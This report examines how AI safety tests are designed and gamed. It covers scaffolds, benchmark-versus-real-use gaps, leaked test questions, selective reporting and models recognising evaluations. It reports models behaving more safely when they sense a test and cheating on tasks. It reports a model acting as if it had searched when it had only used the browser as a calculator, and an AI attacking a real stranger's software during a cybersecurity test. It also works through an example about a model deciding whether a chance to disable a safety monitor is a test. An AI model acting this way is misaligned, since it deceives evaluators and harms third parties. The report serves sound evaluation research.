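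The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance on what to keep the same when testing different models, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Best Practice* gives different advice for scoring and prompting. "Evaluation of outputs should always be comparable," it advises, which means using the same criteria, marking guide and graders for every model. Prompts and settings should be the same if the evaluator wants to compare how models respond to a particular prompt. If the evaluator wants to find out what each model can do, they may need to adapt the prompts and settings, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about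 its abilities.

Adapting prompts introduces errors of its own. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 90% with each. If the results are independent, the best prompt will appear to be about five points better than it is. The network therefore recommends setting aside some questions, typically 20–30%, for the final test and using the rest to adjust the prompts. This removes the false gain but doesn't ensure that each model gets equal effort. An evaluator who works on B's prompts for a week and A's for an hour may produce a real improvement in B that A could have matched. To compare models at their best, evaluators need to put similar effort into each and record how they used it.

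The network drew on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks that the US agency issued in draft in January 2026. The draft lists comparability and performance optimization among its principles for designing a test, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). These two aims can conflict, as the table shows. A uniform setting can also affect models unequally. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that the draft treats internet access as a particularly important decision because models may search for the answers. If every model has access but only one searches for the answers, their scores are not comparable.

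Researchers at Princeton wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement of evaluation. Two AI agents can each complete 70% of their tasks, but one may fail at the same tasks every time while the other fails at different ones from run to run. Despite the equal scores, the first agent's failures are easier to manage, because a hospital that knew which tasks the agent fails could send them to a nurse.

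Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mostly covers tests of ability and excludes refusal tests, red teaming and studies of how models tend to behave. Its scoring rule also makes sense for those safety tests, but is harder to satisfy there. The network says that using the same graders ensures a comparison of the outputs themselves, which is too strong a claim if a grader prefers one model's style. It partly allows for this by telling evaluators to check graders for bias and compare their marks with human judgements. For safety tests, evaluators should do both separately for each model.

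A buyer can also ask for results both under identical conditions and under the conditions that suit each model best, with at least two scorers marking each set. If one model leads every time, the choice of conditions or scorer probably doesn't explain its lead. If the ranking changes, the buyer should treat the models as tied until a test closer to the intended use separates them.

### What benchmark developers say

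People who build safety benchmarks know about many of these problems. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five of them described how they expected people to use their benchmarks and what happened in practice. They thought benchmarks should help people compare models across the industry, measure progress and hold companies to account. But they didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those who worked in industry relied on red teaming, records of real use and user feedback, and they kept changing their tests.

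The developers differed on what to do when human markers disagree. One had worked on mental health, where even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He held repeated training sessions and rounds of marking to bring their judgments closer. Another thought that disagreement reflected real differences between cultures and that a benchmark should represent the full range of views. The first approach makes scores more consistent, but it may do so by imposing one group's definition of harm on everyone.

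Many benchmark makers avoid the problem by leaving out borderline cases. In a review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, developers of 94% of the benchmarks disclosed uncertainty about how to label some items, and developers often set a minimum level of agreement for keeping an item. Leaving out borderline cases would make scores more repeatable, as the more specific prompts did in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, but it would also remove some of the cases in which a buyer most needs to know how a model behaves.

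Only one of the five developers regularly updated his benchmark. The others had no plans to, partly because updating was expensive and they had little idea whether anyone was using their work. Five people recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts can't represent the whole field, but their accounts suggest that a benchmark may stay the same for years because nobody has the money or a reason to revise it, rather than because anyone has checked that its scores are still comparable.

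## Whether benchmark scores predict behaviour in use

Even if chatbot A beat chatbot B on every benchmark, whoever scored the answers, the hospital would still have to work out what would happen on its advice line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in use. According to the report, some risks emerge only in new settings or when a system interacts with other parts of society.

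How much the gap matters depends on what the hospital wants to predict. It needs to know which chatbot will give fewer unsafe replies to choose a product, and how often unsafe replies will occur to decide how many nurses to employ. If two chatbots give unsafe replies 2% and 4% of the time on a benchmark, and 6% and 12% of the time on the advice line, the benchmark ranked them correctly, but the nurses have three times as many unsafe replies to catch as the hospital planned for. Neither the benchmark rates nor the advice line rates show how often a chatbot will make a particular dangerous error, such as telling someone who is having a heart attack to lie down and rest.

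### The same questions inside different software

Gringras, whose reliability estimate of 0.25 came up earlier, measured how much safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold. Six leading models, in the versions available in February 2026, answered 2,617 questions from four benchmarks: BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a set on sycophancy (siding with the user's opinion), and XSTest combined with OR-Bench (refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones). Each model answered in four ways:

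- **Direct call.** The model receives the question and answers it.
- **ReAct.** The model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the question.
- **Critic.** A second copy of the model reviews the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and then combines the answers.

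After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers. The table shows how each scaffold changed the share of safe answers, in percentage points, compared with direct calls.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

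ReAct and the critic had small average effects, which supports the case for uniform tests. Both effects were within two points of zero, the margin Gringras had set in advance for treating two conditions as equivalent. A company that adds a simple scaffold and leaves the question intact may find that the average benchmark score hardly changes.

The support is limited, though. In about three-quarters of the ReAct runs, the model used no tool, so the scaffold amounted to a single call with longer instructions. Results might change much more with an agent that searches the web or edits files. The critic's average also combines gains on some benchmarks with a large loss on BBQ. Where a BBQ passage contained the answer, the critic reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%, apparently because models checking for bias became reluctant to draw conclusions the passage supported. A hospital chatbot with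 a similar critic might say it can't tell whether a patient is allergic to penicillin even when the allergy is in the record.

Map-reduce lowered scores the most, but much of the drop may come from the test. Most of the benchmark questions were multiple choice, and the answer options usually disappeared when the model split a question into parts. When Gringras put the options back in a sample of 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. Llama 4 recovered nothing. The effect also depends on how the scaffold is built, so a buyer can't predict it from the scaffold's name. In a small trial with one model and 50 BBQ questions, the score fell 28 points with this version of map-reduce, but only 4 points with a version built with the LangChain toolkit, which gives every part of the system the original question.

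### Multiple choice or open questions

Patients don't send multiple-choice questions, so Gringras also gave five models matched questions in both formats.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, not safety) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Models looked safer when they answered in their own words than in multiple choice, although they did worse on general knowledge. A program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model marked the open ones, so some of the difference may come from the marking. The format also changed which model came first. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on sycophancy by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus won by 75.0% to 60.0% on the open questions. The open format is closer to ordinary use, but the study didn't compare either result with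 real conversations.

### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Map-reduce hardly changed the sycophancy scores on average. But on the same questions, the share of answers in which Opus resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, reducing Opus's lead from 38 percentage points to 2.4.

One possible explanation is that some models repeat the user's opinions when they split up a question. Opus included the user's politics, values or stated views in half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama 4 did so in a quarter. Both models resisted much less often when those details appeared. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the pattern doesn't prove that the repeated opinions caused the change.

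Overall rankings were steadier. Among the five models with results on all four benchmarks, Opus had the highest average under every scaffold. Llama 4 was last with direct calls but second under map-reduce. The direct test therefore identified the best of the five models but predicted the order of the others poorly. Opus had helped to build the test software, so another team should repeat the comparison with software built some other way.

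Gringras found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in answers and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. This doesn't mean a buyer can ignore scaffolds, because the benchmark's large share mostly reflects differences in difficulty, which don't affect how models rank. Three smaller effects do affect rankings. General differences between models explained 1.5% of the variation, the interaction of model and benchmark 1.9%, and the interaction of model and scaffold 0.5%. So which model looked safest depended more on the benchmark than on the scaffold.

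The data don't show whether an average of all four benchmarks is reliable. Its estimated reliability is 0.25, but that estimate is based on only five models, and its interval runs from 0, which would make the average useless, to 0.88, which would be very good. Leaving out the sycophancy questions raised the estimate to 0.58. Gringras concludes that nobody should use such an average to decide whether to release a model. That is reasonable, because anyone who relies on a score should be able to show that it is reliable.

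### The website and the programming interface

Testers usually send questions to a model through an API, an interface for other programs, while most people use a website or an app. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested the same OpenAI model both ways, with web search on and off. They used 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, another multiple-choice safety benchmark, and ran every question three times.

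| Correct answers | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Web search made the answers less accurate in all four comparisons. On SafetyBench, it also moved the website's score above the API's. These differences are about as large as the three-point gap between the hospital's two chatbots, so testing one chatbot through its API and the other on its website could determine which one scored higher. Even when the API and the website gave the same answer, the answers often cited different sources. On each benchmark, only 4% of the cited web pages appeared in both sets of answers.

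The model occasionally refused a BBQ question on one run and answered it on the next. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if people can get around it by asking again. That may be true of some safeguards, but the model refused only six times in 4,812 responses, and the questions weren't requests for anything dangerous. The study also covers only one model, so it can't show whether rival models would rank differently on the website than through the API.

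### When people do the asking

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with people instead of benchmark questions. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Doctors had already agreed on the right answers.

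The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual source of information, which was usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models, and later had a language model play the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
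| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as people with one, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Information was lost in both directions between people and chatbots. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something the chatbot needed to know. Overall, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of cases, well below their results when tested alone. People then often left the correct suggestion out of their answers. The chatbots typically suggested about two conditions per conversation. Only a third of all their suggestions were correct, and people were not very good at identifying the correct ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar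 words, but the chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether benchmark scores would have predicted these results. They chose 236 questions covering the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

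Simulated patients were only slightly more informative about how real people would do. In scenarios where simulated patients did ten points better at choosing an action, real people did only two or three points better, with a wide margin of error. There was no relationship between how well the two groups named conditions.

These comparisons show that a chatbot's exam results on a topic don't predict how well it will help people with that topic. They don't show whether an exam could identify which chatbot would help people most, since the study had only three. The data also date from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants weren't ill but read descriptions of symptoms. Real patients know their own symptoms better, but they may be too frightened to explain them clearly. The study gives the hospital a strong reason to include patients in its tests, but it doesn't predict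 how often a current chatbot would fail them.

### Forecasts checked against real conversations

The most direct way to check a safety test is to make a forecast, release the model and count what happens. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI did this for ChatGPT. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. A judge model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After the release, the same judge examined real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

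This test is context-specific because its messages come from the deployment in question. Williams and colleagues compared it with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model.

| What they tried to predict | Simulated deployment | Alternative |
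|---|---|---|
| Whether misbehaviour would rise or fall, where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Right 92% of the time | Challenging Prompts: 54% |
| Rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.4 | Closer in 6 of 9 categories | Challenging Prompts: closer in 3 |
| All rates for GPT-5.4 | Closer in 11 of 20 categories | Previous model's rate: closer in 9 |
| Rates for GPT-5.4 that changed at least 1.5-fold | Closer in 8 of 11 categories | Previous model's rate: closer in 3 |

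The Challenging Prompts were barely better than chance at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. But the tailored method did no better overall than assuming no change, which takes no effort. It was useful mainly when behaviour changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning, but the developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even crude forecasts can produce a high correlation. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted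 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the software that runs ChatGPT. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The software around a model can therefore make a forecast inaccurate even when the messages come from real users. Another weakness is that the same judge model graded the replies before and after release. If it routinely missed some kind of misbehaviour, the forecast and the outcome could agree and both be wrong.

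The researchers also ran a version of their test that anyone could use, in which three GPT-5 models wrote the final replies to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Every model received the same messages, so the test was standardized. Its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the version with recent private data. It correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not by enough to choose a product. Still, the result suggests that a standardized test can roughly estimate failure rates if it uses ordinary messages, unlike Challenging Prompts, whose messages also came from real users but were picked by OpenAI because they caused trouble.

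### Evidence that uniform scores predict rankings

Some evidence from outside safety suggests that standardized benchmarks rank models roughly as people would. *TRUEBench* (2025) describes a benchmark for chatbots that help with office work. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.74 with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two replies and vote for the better one. That is a fairly strong relationship, but the benchmark agreed more closely with two exam-style benchmarks, with correlations above 0.9. Votes are also an imperfect guide to safety, because people may prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

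*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) offers a way to improve such predictions by giving more weight to the benchmark questions that best reproduce a known ranking of models, such as a ranking by honesty. In experiments with 4,576 models, the new weights also accurately ranked models not used to set them, including much larger ones. But the known rankings came from reward models, which are AI systems trained to predict human preferences. The experiments therefore show that benchmarks can predict another automated measure, which would still need checking against real use.

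Repairing a benchmark's faults may not improve its predictions much. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that tests of common sense predicted performance on related tasks unevenly. Reworked versions mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals and were not substantially better at predicting performance on those tasks.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used a rare natural experiment to compare benchmark scores with finished work. In June 2026, a US export control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Hua followed 297 of these users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When they had access to Fable 5, the share of their proposed changes accepted into a project within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher (interval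 −1.4 to 4.3).

This is weaker evidence against benchmarks than the title suggests. More than 90% of the changes were accepted, so the acceptance rate had little room to rise. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, the programmers had approved 95% of the accepted ones themselves. A better model might have produced better code, or saved its users hours of work, without changing the acceptance rate. Anyone who checks a safety test against outcomes faces the same difficulty. If nurses already stop nearly every unsafe reply, counting the patients harmed will do little to show which chatbot is safer.

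### Rare and severe failures

None of these studies shows that a test can predict how often a rare catastrophic failure will happen. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users a week, according to figures cited by Encarnación and colleagues. If each had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 90 times a week.

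The OpenAI method did pass one test of whether it can find new problems. When the researchers applied it to GPT-5.1 after the fact, it revealed calculator hacking, the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT over the period. But that behaviour was fairly common, and one success doesn't show how many rarer problems the method would miss.

Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations in which serious failures are more likely, then correcting the estimate for that choice, as in the hospital's test with extra emergencies. This works only if testers know roughly which conversations are risky, and old conversations may not trigger a failure that depends on a new ability or tool. Testers can also search for the worst thing a model will do under attack. This may prove that a disaster is possible, but it won't show how often one will occur.

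### Whether anyone has checked the tailored tests

Supporters of context-specific tests often criticize benchmarks for failing to predict outcomes, but few have checked whether their own tests predict them. Epic's sepsis model showed that good results at some hospitals may not carry over to another. OpenAI's forecasts are the best available check on a tailored safety test, and their results were mixed even though the company could use conversations from the product it was testing.

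Most testers don't have such records and simulate the users instead. Several studies have compared simulated users with real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 31 language models and 451 people worked through the same 165 tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong, and many rated the agent more favourably.

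Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the shopper changed the success rate by up to nine points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a hospital with many such patients would have particular reason to distrust simulations.

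The hospital could check its test by writing down its forecast before launch and then having clinicians mark a random sample of real drafts using the same guide. In the earlier safety case, 11.5% of 600 draft replies were unsafe. If clinicians marked another 600 drafts after launch, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference of more than about four percentage points. A sample of that size would be enough to reveal a badly wrong forecast of the ordinary failure rate, but not of rare failures.

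## Which kind of test is easier to game

If clinicians found far more unsafe drafts after launch than the hospital's test had predicted, the forecast might have been poor, or the chatbot might have scored well for reasons unrelated to safety. Gaming means raising a score without improving the property it is meant to measure, and it can happen without anyone being dishonest.

Two old observations help explain why important tests attract gaming. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He was thinking of central banks, which had noticed that the money supply moved with spending, but found that the link weakened when they tried to steer the economy by it. His observation is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The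 psychologist Donald Campbell concluded in 1976 that heavy reliance on a social statistic also corrupts the activity it describes. A school under pressure over exam results may neglect subjects that the exam leaves out, and a developer under pressure over refusal scores may produce a chatbot that also refuses harmless questions.

Tailored tests can also be gamed. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft cites Goodhart's law, as Marks notes, but Marks also warns that an organization can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without having assessed the right risk.

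There are four main routes to a false score.

| Route | How it could help chatbot B | Tests most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in training data | B has already seen the questions with safe answers | Public tests with fixed questions |
| Training towards the test | The developer drills B on thousands of similar questions | Any test with a known format |
| Choosing which results to report | The supplier runs several tests and shows the hospital the best result | Tailored tests and voluntary benchmarks |
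| Behaving differently when tested | B is more careful when it recognizes a test | Artificial tests of either kind |

### Twenty minutes in a laboratory

From the 1990s until 2017, Europe measured new cars' emissions with a uniform laboratory test that engineers could prepare for. Each car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h, and engineers knew in advance how fast it would be going at every second.

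The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared the official figures with drivers' fuel records. In 2001 new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test. By 2015 they emitted about 42% more, so a car with an official figure of 120 grams per kilometre produced about 170 on the road. Manufacturers could create much of this gap within the rules, for example by charging the battery before the test and tuning engines to the speeds in the test cycle. The gap also differed between models, so the figures were less useful even for choosing between two cars.

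Volkswagen broke emissions rules by installing software that detected tests from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and on the road some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the first clear evidence when they put portable equipment in three diesel cars and drove them in traffic. Two Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

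In 2017 Europe added a test on public roads. It lasts 90 to 120 minutes and includes town, country and motorway driving, so a manufacturer can't prepare for an exact sequence of speeds. But traffic, weather and the driver now affect the result, so the same car can produce quite different readings on two trips. Regulators allowed for this by at first letting a new diesel model emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. From 2020 it could emit 1.43 times the limit, with the extra 43% as a margin for errors in the portable equipment. With a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, a car that emitted 110 would still pass.

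The road test was therefore too imprecise to rank similar cars, but it could catch one that emitted ten times the limit. Diesel cars approved under it were much cleaner than earlier models. For fuel consumption, which buyers do compare, Europe kept a laboratory test but made it longer and more demanding. The gap between official and real figures shrank, then began to grow again. In Germany, the ICCT estimated the gap at about 8% for cars registered in 2018 and 14% for those registered in 2022.

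### Leaked questions and well-practised models

Public benchmarks end up on websites, and developers train models on much of the web, so a model's training data may include the test questions. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI checked for this by writing more than 1,000 new questions to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions, but the scores of the leading models of the time hardly dropped.

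A moderate leak could change the hospital's choice. If B's training data had included 40% of the benchmark's questions with safe answers, and B repeated those answers, its score would rise from 91% to 94.6%, just above A's 94%. Testing B on 2,000 fresh questions would expose the false gain of 3.6 points. With only 200 fresh questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

Training data can also describe a test without containing any of its questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models scored as safer on safety benchmarks after training on artificial documents about how such evaluations work. The models didn't mention that they were being tested, so anyone checking their reasoning for signs of test awareness would have found none.

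A developer can train for the style of a test even when its questions are new. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on people's votes, receives new questions every day. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be a real improvement at answering the public's questions. But developers had very unequal access to the data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while the developers of 83 open-weight models had received less than 30% combined.

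The leaderboard also let some developers test unreleased versions privately and withdraw the scores. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points to a developer's top score. A model with a 100-point lead over a rival would be expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

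Such a gain is partly real if the developer releases the winning version. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place, but the downloadable version later entered the rankings at 32nd. Several of the researchers, including Singh, worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Chatbot Arena measures popularity, not safety, but a safety leaderboard that let developers withdraw scores would have the same weakness.

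### Tests that the supplier designs

A supplier that writes its own test can get a high score without leaked questions by writing easy ones. Chatbot A does much better on complete messages than on vague ones. If 95% of the test messages were complete, A's supplier could truthfully report a score of 97%, although its score on the hospital's own mix of messages is 84%.

Suppliers can also game pass marks. Suppose the hospital accepts a chatbot if no more than 2% of 300 test replies are unsafe. A chatbot that gives unsafe replies 3% of the time has a 20% chance of passing. If the supplier commissions three such tests from different firms and shows the hospital only the best result, the chance rises to 49%. The supplier might also decide what counts as unsafe after seeing the replies.

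There are few documented cases in AI. One of the closest involves Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing but settled, agreeing to disclose how it defined and calculated any such measure. No court decided whether the figure was false. The shortage of other cases isn't very reassuring, because outsiders can seldom repeat a test that a company built around its own product.

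There is better evidence from drug trials. Each manufacturer designs trials around its own drug, often comparing it with a rival drug. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. Of the trials sponsored by manufacturers, 90% favoured the sponsor's drug, and different companies' trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions. A sponsor can get a favourable result without inventing data, by choosing the rival drug's dose, the patients and the measure of success.

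A developer can also set the terms for an outside evaluator. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, so this is not a case of gaming. The reviewers expect different terms in future. But a developer with a veto could commission several reviews and publish only the favorable ones without readers being able to tell.

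### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect a test, but language models increasingly detect tests without being designed to. This evaluation awareness was common in the leading models by late 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in nearly every case the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

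The rise hasn't been steady. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness of being tested in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but in only 16% from the later GPT-5.6 Sol. A lower figure may mean that a model recognizes fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that awareness in Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the American level within months.

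#### Whether realism helps

OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations provide the best evidence that realistic tests are harder to recognize. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests 5.1% of the time, close to the 5.4% rate for real ones. The model labelled traditional evaluations as tests almost every time. The traditional evaluations OpenAI names are coding benchmarks, so the difference in subject may account for some of the gap between them and the conversations.

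Test length may also matter. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), AI characters commented more on being tested as the questions went on within one conversation. Each character took the test only once, so this is only an illustration, but starting a new conversation for each question is an easy precaution.

Context-specific tests can disguise ordinary questions much better than rare opportunities to misbehave, however, because such opportunities may be much more common in tests than in real use. Imagine that one conversation in 10,000 is a test, and that a chance to disable a safety monitor comes up in 1% of tests but in only one in ten million real conversations. A model that knew these figures and was given that chance should conclude that there was a 91% probability it was being tested, even if the imitation were perfect. A vague message about a sore leg gives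 no such clue, since it is about as common in a good test as on the advice line.

#### Whether recognition changes conduct

Recognizing a test affects the result only if the model then behaves differently. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a model refused 63.3% of the time when it had mentioned being evaluated and 36.3% when it hadn't. This difference doesn't show that awareness caused the refusals, because a crudely harmful request both looks like a test and deserves a refusal.

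Experiments that tell a model it is being tested are more informative. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models this greatly reduced the measured bias in their answers. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice calls this work, which took a few days and covered one task, very tentative. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which stated awareness of being tested had little effect on benchmark behaviour.

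Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and false descriptions. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For instance, an agent might ignore a warning because it assumes that the test is about finishing the job.

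A belief that nobody real is involved can be dangerous too. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test that AISI ran with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation for AISI and added more and more evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model kept attacking, although when asked separately it often said that an attack would cause harm. It frequently called the target simulated, for unsound reasons.

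Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay and in a larger set of simulated scenarios. They also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment evaluation, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

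Developers could do more to settle this. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state to look for awareness of being tested. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked this awareness to a choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

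Without such an estimate, the same test can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose the first model recognizes 95% of test scenarios and acts unsafely in 1% of those, but acts unsafely in 10% of the scenarios it believes are real. Its measured rate will be about 1.5%. A second model that never recognizes a test and acts unsafely 4% of the time will appear nearly three times as dangerous, but in real use the first will act unsafely more than twice as often.

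### What each remedy closes

No single remedy blocks all four routes, and some make scores harder to compare.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden items | Training on the questions | Training for the style, selective reporting, recognition | None between models, but outsiders can't judge the questions |
| Rotation | Reuse of leaked questions | The same three | Scores from different dates may not match |
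| Random choice of context | Most training towards particular scenarios, and the choice of easy ones | Selective reporting, recognition | Little if every model gets the same draw, a lot if each gets its own |
| Outside evaluators | Selective reporting, if they choose the tests and publish everything | Leaks, training for the style, recognition | Evaluators may use different methods |

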